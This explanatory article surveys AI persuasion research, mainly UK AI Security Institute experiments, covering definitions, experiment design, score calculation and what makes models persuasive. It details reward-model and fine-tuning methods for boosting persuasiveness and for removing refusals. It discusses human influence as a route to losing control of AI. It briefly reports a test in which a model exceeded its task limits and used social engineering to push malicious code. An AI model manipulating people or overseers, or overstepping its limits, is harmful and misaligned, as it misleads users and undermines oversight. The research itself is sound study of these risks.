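# How persuasive and manipulative are current AI language models? What AI safety institutes have measured, and why the capability is hard to bound

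## Who tests whether AI models can persuade people, and what do they mean by persuasion and manipulation?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. To measure it, researchers ask participants for their view of, say, a public policy or an investment, and have some of them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. They then measure how much more those participants' views changed than the views of people who had no such discussion. Universities, AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these experiments, and AISI has run some of the largest.

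### Language models

The chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words or more (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). People wrote some of those words to persuade, so a model can pick up persuasive styles of writing before anyone asks it to persuade.

After this initial training, the developer shapes how the model behaves in conversation, a stage called post-training. A common method is to score many of the model's replies and adjust the model to produce more of the kinds that score highly. Developers mostly reward replies that users find helpful, and they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But a developer, or a researcher exploring what is possible, can just as well use this method to reward replies that change people's minds. Even without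 such training, a model will often try to persuade someone if instructed to.

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, publishing the weights makes many safeguards largely infeasible, since users can retrain a model to stop refusing requests. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable available at a given time.

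### The institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies the risks they pose and reports its findings to officials and developers. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its work with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary.

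AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of that testing concerns skills that an expert or a computer can grade from the model's output alone, such as finding a flaw in software or writing a laboratory protocol. Persuasion is harder to grade this way. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of AISI's Human Influence team, Gausen (2025) explained that an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what that person already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place. The team therefore relies mainly on experiments with people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports over 80,000 participants in dozens of studies, although Gausen had spoken of nearly 100,000 a year earlier.

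The best-known part of this work is on whether models can change people's minds in an argument. In three experiments, AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. The team also studies whether people grow attached to chatbots. It followed 3,500 people for a month as they talked with models that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. To measure how well a model reads people's intentions and draws out personal information, the team built a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and the AI can take either role. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, which measures whether models admit to being AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. In an earlier AISI survey of over a thousand people, most respondents thought that AI should disclose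 that it is not human.

Governments have also tested models together, though mainly for other dangers. AISI and its American counterpart examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An international exercise in 2025 covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. None of the joint tests that AISI lists has persuasion as its stated subject, but the list doesn't show what the American, Chinese, Singaporean, Japanese and South Korean bodies have tested and published on their own. In the European Union, developers do much of the testing. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks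 that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

### What the words mean

*Persuasion* is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. It works through the other person's judgement, so that person can in principle resist. The definition excludes coercion, because it removes options, and nudging, because it rearranges them, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The *persuadee* is the person a model or human tries to persuade. In some automated tests, a second language model plays this role.

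*Rational persuasion* openly offers people reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* is persuasion that covertly bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives the example of emotional framing, which can sway a judgement through feeling rather than the merits of the argument. *Deception* is manipulation that works by giving someone false beliefs. Jones and Bergen, drawing on earlier philosophical work, also say that someone persuaded by good reasons knows why they changed their mind and stands by the change, while someone who discovers that they were manipulated feels "played".

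Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the terms differently, reserving "persuasion" for giving reasons and treating manipulation as something separate. This partly matches ordinary speech. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" more broadly because that suits experiments better. A model told to change someone's mind will probably mix honest argument with less honest methods, and the experimenter sees only the combined effect, not how much of it came from the reasons given. For the same reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Their subject is manipulation, but either honest or manipulative persuasion could have produced the change.

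The word "intentional" is hard to apply when the persuader is a machine, since philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by looking at how a system behaves under different incentives. They call deception *strategic* when a system can give true answers if its instructions or rewards favour them, but gives misleading answers if those are rewarded more. An experimenter can check for that without a theory of machine minds. Intention in the definition of persuasion can be read the same way, so that a model attempts to persuade when its instructions or training push its output towards changing someone's mind.

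### Three awkward cases

Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage using only true facts, but leaves out every fact that counts against it. If the user knows the chatbot is an advocate, this is rational persuasion, like a barrister's, and the user can check the facts and look for the other side. But if the chatbot poses as a neutral adviser, the user has no reason to look, and the conversation moves towards manipulation even though every sentence is true. Jones and Bergen say there may be no bright line between persuasion and manipulation when a speaker uses facts selectively. Akbulut and colleagues had to test cases near this boundary. In the milder of their two test conditions, the model had a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and even the control group's information cards favoured one option.

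A chatbot may also support its case with a wrong statistic when nobody told it to mislead and no reward favoured the error. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Akbulut and colleagues would not call it deception, because they require a deliberate effort to cause false beliefs, as does Gausen. Jones and Bergen do count it, since a false belief results, but they concede that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name. The narrower usage fits the definition of manipulation more closely, because a mistake exploits nothing, though the persuadee ends up just as misinformed. If a developer rewards a model for changing minds, and invented statistics change minds, training can make the inventions more frequent without anyone having asked for a lie, and they then become what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception.

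In the last case, a companion chatbot says nothing false. It remembers a lonely man's birthday, asks after his sister, and some weeks later recommends a subscription from the company that runs it. AISI's researchers use a separate term, relationship-seeking, for output that encourages users to treat a model as a social partner. Such output isn't persuasion unless it aims to change someone's mind. Here the chatbot's warmth has a hidden commercial purpose, and the recommendation relies on the man's attachment when it should rely on reasons, so the case counts as manipulation. Disclosing at the start that the chatbot sells subscriptions would help somewhat, because less would be covert, but the chatbot would still be exploiting his loneliness. The subscription might even be good for him, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it undermines a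 person's ability to decide for themselves. In their account, it does harm through its outcome only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

### Capability and propensity

Evaluators distinguish between a model's *capability*, which is how well it can do something, and its *propensity*, which is how readily it attempts it. A model can be capable of something and still seldom attempt it.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting how often the model used manipulative techniques, both when its instructions called for them and when it had only a hidden goal to pursue. They separately measured how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, and found that frequent use of the techniques did not reliably go with success. Many tests don't separate propensity from success. Dementaviciute and colleagues, who compared nine automated tests of persuasion, deliberately scored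 a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that had no effect, because refusals are part of how a model behaves when the public uses it. But under that rule a low score can come from a clumsy model or from a skilful one that declined the task. The difference matters for safety because someone with access to the weights may be able to remove the reluctance, and the skill will still be there.

### Why governments study it

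Much of the concern is about misuse, where people use a model to persuade or manipulate others. AISI cites reports from the past year of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to scale up recruitment. Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape opinion, also use AI. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. These reports show that such groups use AI, but they contain little about whether the targets changed their minds, as AISI notes about its own examples.

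Elections raise a related worry, since voters increasingly ask chatbots about politics and whoever controls a chatbot could bias its answers. However, advertisers and campaigners have refined persuasion for a long time, and Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that models add little to the best human messages, or that AI-written messages from opposing sides cancel out. Persuasion also has good uses. Simon mentions drawing people away from harmful conspiracy theories and helping them stop smoking, so governments have reason not to want the ability removed entirely.

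The last reason concerns AI systems themselves. Developers rely on people to supervise their models by approving risky actions, holding passwords or deciding whether to shut a system down. A model that could persuade these people would not need to defeat the technical barriers. Gausen therefore calls human influence a "weak link" in other dangers, including the theft of a model's weights and the loss of human control over AI. AISI saw a small example in one of its own cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. A model went beyond the limits of its task and used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security, to try to make the maintainer of an open-source software project accept malicious code.

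## What does a persuasion score measure?

A persuasion score is usually the *persuasive effect*, the difference in average agreement with a view between people whom a model tried to persuade and people who talked with a model about something else. An effect of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 means the persuasive conversation left people's agreement 10 points higher, on average, than it would otherwise have been.

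### One experiment, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's experiments on more than 700 political issues. Many other studies share their design. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Software randomly picked a political statement for each participant, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, how much they thought it was a bad idea, and how much they agreed that it would have good consequences. The researchers subtracted the "bad idea" rating from 100, so that a high number always meant agreement with the statement, and averaged the three. Someone who answered 40, 70 and 35 would get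 a first rating of 35, the average of 40, 30 and 35.

Software then assigned each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, a model argued for the statement. It was told to persuade the participant without revealing that aim, and to strengthen the agreement of people who already agreed. In the control group, a model chatted about a harmless subject such as dogs, cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Everyone then answered the same three questions again, and the researchers finished by explaining the experiment's purpose.

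People can change their answers between two ratings for many reasons, such as having second thoughts or reading the question differently. Because people are assigned to groups at random, these influences should affect both groups about equally. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, explains that any remaining difference between the groups reflects the treatment plus random noise.

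### From ratings to a score

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*persuasive effect = average second rating in the treatment group − average second rating in the control group*

Suppose an experiment tests whether a model can raise support for free bus travel. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group (invented data) | People | Average first rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
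| Treatment | 1,000 | 48 | 60 |
| Control | 1,000 | 50 | 51 |

The formula gives 60 − 51 = 9 points. The treatment group rose by 12 points, but that is too high an estimate of the effect, because the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion. The estimate of 9 is a little too low, because the treatment group happened to start 2 points behind. Suppose that, within each group, every extra point on the first rating goes with 0.9 extra points on the second. The lower start then accounts for 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points, and the adjusted effect is 9 + 1.8 = 10.8 points.

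Researchers usually make this correction with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on an outcome at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders using a regression of this form:

*second rating = constant + b × first rating + issue + group + c × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + noise*

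The group term is the persuasive effect, which is the gap in second ratings between, for example, people who talked with a persuasive AI and control participants who gave the same first rating on the same issue. The number *b* corresponds to the 0.9 in the invented example. The issue term accounts for some policies being more popular than others. The last few terms account for the same people appearing in more than one conversation, since participants could return for more sessions and each human persuader held many conversations. Three of the studies produced 16,088 conversations with only 4,055 persuadees. If the regression treated every conversation as coming from a new person, the results would look more certain than they are.

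Adjusting for the first rating also makes the estimate more precise, because people's answers differ far more from other people's than from their own earlier ones. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken AI conversations, the control group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. If the correlation were that high in both groups, the adjustment would add as much precision as recruiting eight times as many people.

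Researchers report precision as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. Suppose the ratings in the bus example have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 27 points, and the two ratings correlate at 0.9. The interval is 6.6 to 11.4 for the unadjusted effect of 9, and a much narrower 9.8 to 11.8 for the adjusted effect of 10.8. The interval only allows for chance, so it would be just as narrow if half the participants had answered to please the researchers.

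A small control group can also skew many scores at once. In one experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 1,400 control participants were the baseline for nearly 27,000 people in persuasive conversations. If those 1,400 happened to give unusually low ratings, every model would look more persuasive than it is, although comparisons between models would still be sound.

### What an average can hide

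An average effect of 10 points can arise in different ways. In a group of 100 people, everyone might move by 10 points, or 20 people might move by 50 points each while the rest don't move at all. It's also possible that 60 people rise by 20 points, 20 stay put, and 20 react against the argument and fall by 10. The difference matters to a campaign, because someone who moves from 20 to 70 has changed sides, whereas someone who moves from 70 to 80 probably already supported the policy.

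No experiment can measure the effect on a single person, because nobody can have both the persuasive and the neutral conversation first. But researchers can count how many people cross the midpoint of the scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with a persuasive AI. This count treats a move from 45 to 55 the same as a move from 5 to 95. Some opponents would also have crossed the midpoint after a neutral conversation, so the figure is most useful alongside the same count for the control group.

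Some indirect evidence suggests that people respond to arguments in fairly similar ways. Tailoring an argument to a person should help most when different people respond to different arguments, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that it added less than half a point. But the gain may also have been small because the models tailored their arguments badly.

### Choices that change the number

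The same conversation can get a very different score depending on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of a conversation with it. The message raised agreement by about 6 points over a control group that had a neutral chat, and the conversation raised it by about 9. The conversation's score is therefore about 9 points if it is compared with neutral chat, which measures its whole effect, but only about 3 if it is compared with the written message, which measures what conversation adds to text.

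A control group that does nothing creates a different problem, because ten minutes with any chatbot might change how people answer. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked with a chatbot about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics were about how people interact with chatbots, so simply using one could have changed participants' views on those topics. Akbulut and colleagues set a more demanding baseline by giving their control group one-sided information cards. Their scores measure the effect of talking with the model beyond that of reading the cards, so they can't be compared directly with scores measured against neutral chat.

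Some studies use human persuaders as the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven of these and found almost no average difference between models and people. A score near zero in such a study means the model did about as well as the humans, and both may have been quite persuasive. Researchers can run several control groups in the same experiment to see how much the baseline matters. The first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, for example, included both neutral chat and neutral text.

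A persuasion score also depends on which issues a study includes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies, so a study that used only one of them could have reported either figure. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the analysis with each issue left out in turn. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, where one task was to click repeatedly on a screen to raise money for a cause. People who had talked with a persuasive AI clicked more often, but when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty, the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.

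A persuasion score also depends on where participants start. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so even a persuasive model will score poorly on a policy that nearly everyone supports. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore chose policies with moderate support. Across their experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants but 15.2 for those who initially disagreed. Anyone comparing scores from two studies should check whether either counted only opponents.

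Opponents who were exposed to persuasion must be compared with a control group of opponents. People who give an unusually low first rating tend to give a somewhat higher one the next time, even without persuasion, and comparing them with a control group that started equally low removes this effect. Researchers can also rerun the analysis without people who started near the ends of the scale. In *The AI's Poker Face*, this left the results largely unchanged.

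### Dropout, inattention and guessing

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the experiment. If people who dislike the model's arguments leave early, the score will overstate how persuasive the model was. In one experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 1.5% of the control group left before the second rating, compared with 4.9% of people assigned to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. As a check, the researchers reused each missing person's first rating as their second, which assumes the conversation did not change their view. The highest score for a model without extra persuasion training fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 points.

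Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a stricter check, *Lee bounds*, which removes people from the group that lost fewer participants until both groups have kept the same share. They did this once by removing the people with the highest outcomes and once by removing those with the lowest, which gave a worst case and a best case. AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders in both cases.

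Other participants stay but pay little attention, and some may be bots. Their answers have little to do with the conversation, so they usually pull the score towards zero. If one in ten participants answers at random, a true effect of 10 points among the rest will appear as 9. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants about their online news habits in a question that also told them to ignore it and choose "Television or print news only". Participants also had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer made sense. Running such checks before assigning people to groups is safest, because removing those who fail afterwards can make the groups unequal. However, strict screening leaves a sample that probably reads more carefully than the general public does.

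The hardest problem to rule out is the *experimenter demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to match. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for free buses, and then sees the same question again, can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. A chat about dogs gives no such clue, so the bias could affect only the group that heard the arguments.

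One way to test for it is to tell some participants what the researchers expect. Mummolo and Peterson did this in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which repeated five earlier experiments with over 12,000 participants, and found that it did not change the effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

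But Mummolo and Peterson's participants had not just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for one side, so evidence from chatbot studies is more directly relevant. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that the chatbot was intended to persuade reduced its effect by 6.8 points, while a label identifying it only as an AI made almost no difference. Participants eager to please the researchers would more likely have moved towards the chatbot's view after seeing the notice, unless they guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist.

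Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also contacted their participants again five to ten months later. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, which is hard to explain as politeness. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could still have inflated the immediate score.

### How to read a score

A score is an average for a particular model, prompt, population, medium and set of issues, and it can change if any of these changes. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart scored 8.6 and 11.8 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Their participants were not a representative sample, but weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education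 made little difference. Weighting can't correct for other ways people who take paid surveys may differ from those who don't.

Percentage points can also be misread, because their meaning depends on the outcome measured. On an agreement scale, an effect of 10 points means that the average rating was 10 points higher, not that 10% of people changed their minds. For a yes-or-no action, the effect is the change in the percentage of people who took it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found an effect of 19.7 points on petition signing in their second experiment, or about 20 more signatures per 100 people. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, each participant could give away part of a £1 bonus, so one point was a penny.

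To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the 6.8 points came to a quarter of a standard deviation. Dividing this way puts results on a common scale even when the studies measured different things. The outcomes in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined included changes in attitude, intentions to act, and ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. Someone can rate a message as persuasive without being any more likely to act on it.

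Ratios can make the same results look larger. The prompt that told models to use facts was "27% more persuasive" than the basic one, a difference of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. In the donation experiment, AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI was therefore more than three times as effective, a difference of 14.7 pence, but that ratio compares only the increases over the control group. If the control group had given 30 pence on average (an invented figure), the average donation would have been about 51 pence with AI and 37 pence with the fundraisers, which is 1.4 times as much.

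The ratio is also much less certain than the difference. The 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect was 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference between AI and the fundraisers was 14.7 pence, AI was about eleven times as effective if the fundraisers' effect was at the low end of that interval, and a little over twice as effective if it was at the high end. The interval for the difference was narrower, from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

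## What makes one model more persuasive than another?

In AISI's experiments on political issues, the least persuasive model raised agreement by about 1 point and the most persuasive by almost 12, before any special training. To find out where such differences come from, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models' size, training and instructions, gave some models information about the person they were trying to persuade, and compared conversations with single written messages. For leading models, training and instructions mattered more than personal data, and probably more than making the models larger. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions also made many factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false.

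### The three experiments

The researchers collected their data between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the study in *Science* in December 2025. In the first experiment, 13 models argued about ten policies. Participants then discussed one of 697 other political positions with GPT-4o, bringing the total to 707 issues. The second experiment trained models on these conversations to test whether that made them more persuasive. The third compared two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which were among the leading models of spring 2025.

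Reports of the study's size differ. The abstract in *Science* gives 76,977 participants and 19 models, and AISI's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, also gives over 76,000 participants. Some later reports give about 42,300 people and 17 models. The larger participant count adds up the three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so anyone who joined two of them is counted twice. The study had 42,357 different participants, counted by Prolific account.

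The two model counts probably differ because the study's list calls two sizes of Meta's Llama "Llama 3" in the first experiment and "Llama 3.1" in the second. Counting these separately gives 19 models, and counting each size once gives 17. The study is therefore best described as having 17 distinct models and 42,357 people, who took part 76,977 times.

### Model size

The researchers measured a model's scale by *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training, which increases with the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training Grok 3 took an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as training the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B.

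Comparing finished products would mix up the effect of scale with the effect of post-training. The researchers therefore took open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families and trained them all on the same 100,000 example dialogues. Among these models, ten times as much compute went with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest raised agreement by 1.2 points and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, by 8.7. Across all 17 models, the best-fitting line was:

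*persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)*

Each further 1.59 points therefore requires ten times as much compute. The researchers put a leading model of the time at 10.6 points, so the trend predicts about 12.2 points with ten times the compute and 13.8 with a hundred times. These predictions go beyond the data, and the trend could flatten.

Among the seven models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the link between compute and persuasiveness was much weaker. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with only 0.32 extra points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out either no effect of scale or one as large as in the full set of models. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but scored 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Several developers keep their compute figures secret,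 so the figures for their models are outside estimates.

AISI was less cautious in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which states that persuasiveness rises with scale in both open and closed models. The study's analysis supports this for the uniformly trained open models but not for the closed ones.

### Training a model to persuade

The two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. Researchers believe they are the same size, yet the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, slightly more than the gain the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI's post-training is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

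In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models for persuasion themselves, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One method was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a *reward model*, a model trained to score possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

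1. The researchers took 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first experiment, along with the participants' ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In each new conversation, whenever it was the AI's turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 different replies (20 in the third experiment).
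4. The reward model scored each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far.
5. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

The reward model only chose among replies that the persuading model could already write, without changing that model's weights, so the benefit depends on how much those replies vary. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the replies are nearly alike, the standard deviation is small, so choosing the best one gains little. The scores must also predict persuasiveness well, or the highest-scoring reply will be no more persuasive than the others.

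For the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning added 0.3, which could easily be chance. The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points. In the same experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 points without the reward model, although it took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train. The difference between 9.0 and 8.6 could be chance, so the small model matched GPT-4o but did not clearly beat it.

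A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a laptop, but this one relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's commercial service on tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. Anyone avoiding OpenAI would need to train an open model to do the scoring, and the experiment did not test how well that works. Conversations with measured outcomes are also hard to get. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts from later experiments, partly because others could use them for this kind of training. Still, the result suggests that a group with modest computing power could build a highly persuasive system, which makes the capability harder to control.

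For models that developers had already post-trained, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model can do, because all the replies it compared followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model could pick the best story, for example, but couldn't choose statistics instead.

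Fine-tuning may have failed because it used only successful conversations. Some of these probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and imitating them doesn't teach a model what separates a good reply from a poor one. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that rarely refuses requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which ended the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used *preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model's weights to favour the better of two answers, in this case the argument that had changed people's minds more. In the study, 835 American adults each read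 texts on ten issues. The texts were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, possibly because its data came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning. The two studies' results on fine-tuning may be compatible, because the models had different abilities beforehand. A model trained on conspiracy websites may first need to learn how to write an ordinary argument, whereas the Llama models in AISI's experiment could already argue a case in conversation.

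There are also reasons to give this smaller study less weight. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance. In their experiment, GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though GPT-4 was given a profile of each reader and told to persuade them. But in AISI's first experiment, short messages by the related model GPT-4o did change people's views.

### Instructions, personal data and conversation

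In each conversation, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The effects below are averages over all three experiments, and the numbers of claims come from the third.

| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
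| Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (basic) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the persuadee's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Ask and listen before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Models were most persuasive when they supplied facts, while appealing to a person's own values worked less well than using no strategy. The instruction to ask and listen first comes from *deep canvassing*, which human campaigners have used successfully door to door. It may work less well for a chatbot, because people may see an AI as less empathetic. The results therefore show how well current models use these strategies, not that the strategies themselves are weak.

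The researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to a person. They put the participant's first rating and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, education and party, and gave the same kinds of details to the reward model. Together these methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point.

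Some earlier findings sound far larger. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4, given personal information about someone, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than human persuaders without that information. This figure combines the effect of personal data with the difference between GPT-4 and a human.

In AISI's experiments, even a model with no personal data could read what the participant wrote and respond to it, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of knowing about the participant in advance. The personal data was also the kind that a short survey collects. A chatbot that has had months of private conversations with someone would know much more, and these experiments don't show how much that would help it persuade them.

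Conversation made a bigger difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 had a persuasive effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with it had an effect 3.6 points larger. The gap was similar for GPT-4o, and more than a third of GPT-4o's conversational effect remained a month later. These comparisons don't isolate the value of back-and-forth discussion, though, because a nine-minute conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message.

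### The number of claims

The instructions that made models most persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. A figure for last year's rent increases counts because someone could look it up, but the opinion that rents are too high does not.

GPT-4o identified 466,769 such claims in 668,823 AI messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), giving a brief reason and links to its sources. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

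To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages and rated their accuracy. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their ratings at 0.84. The agreement is good, but it might have been weaker in a random sample. The researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from very inaccurate to very accurate, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence about messages from other models.

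Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the combinations they tested, and for 75% among models that developers had post-trained. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Being told to use facts also increased its persuasiveness more than it increased the older version's.

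However, these results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to use facts can also change a conversation's tone and length. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, but the 95% interval was 0.09 to 0.99. In the third experiment, models that tried to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive.

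The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's success. For the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a better choice of claims or better timing.

Later evidence makes the link more convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and differences in the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the differences in their persuasiveness. The number of claims was also more closely linked to persuasiveness than the number of words. When the researchers slowed AI to human speed and limited it to short messages, it made about a third as many claims and lost its lead over the best human group.

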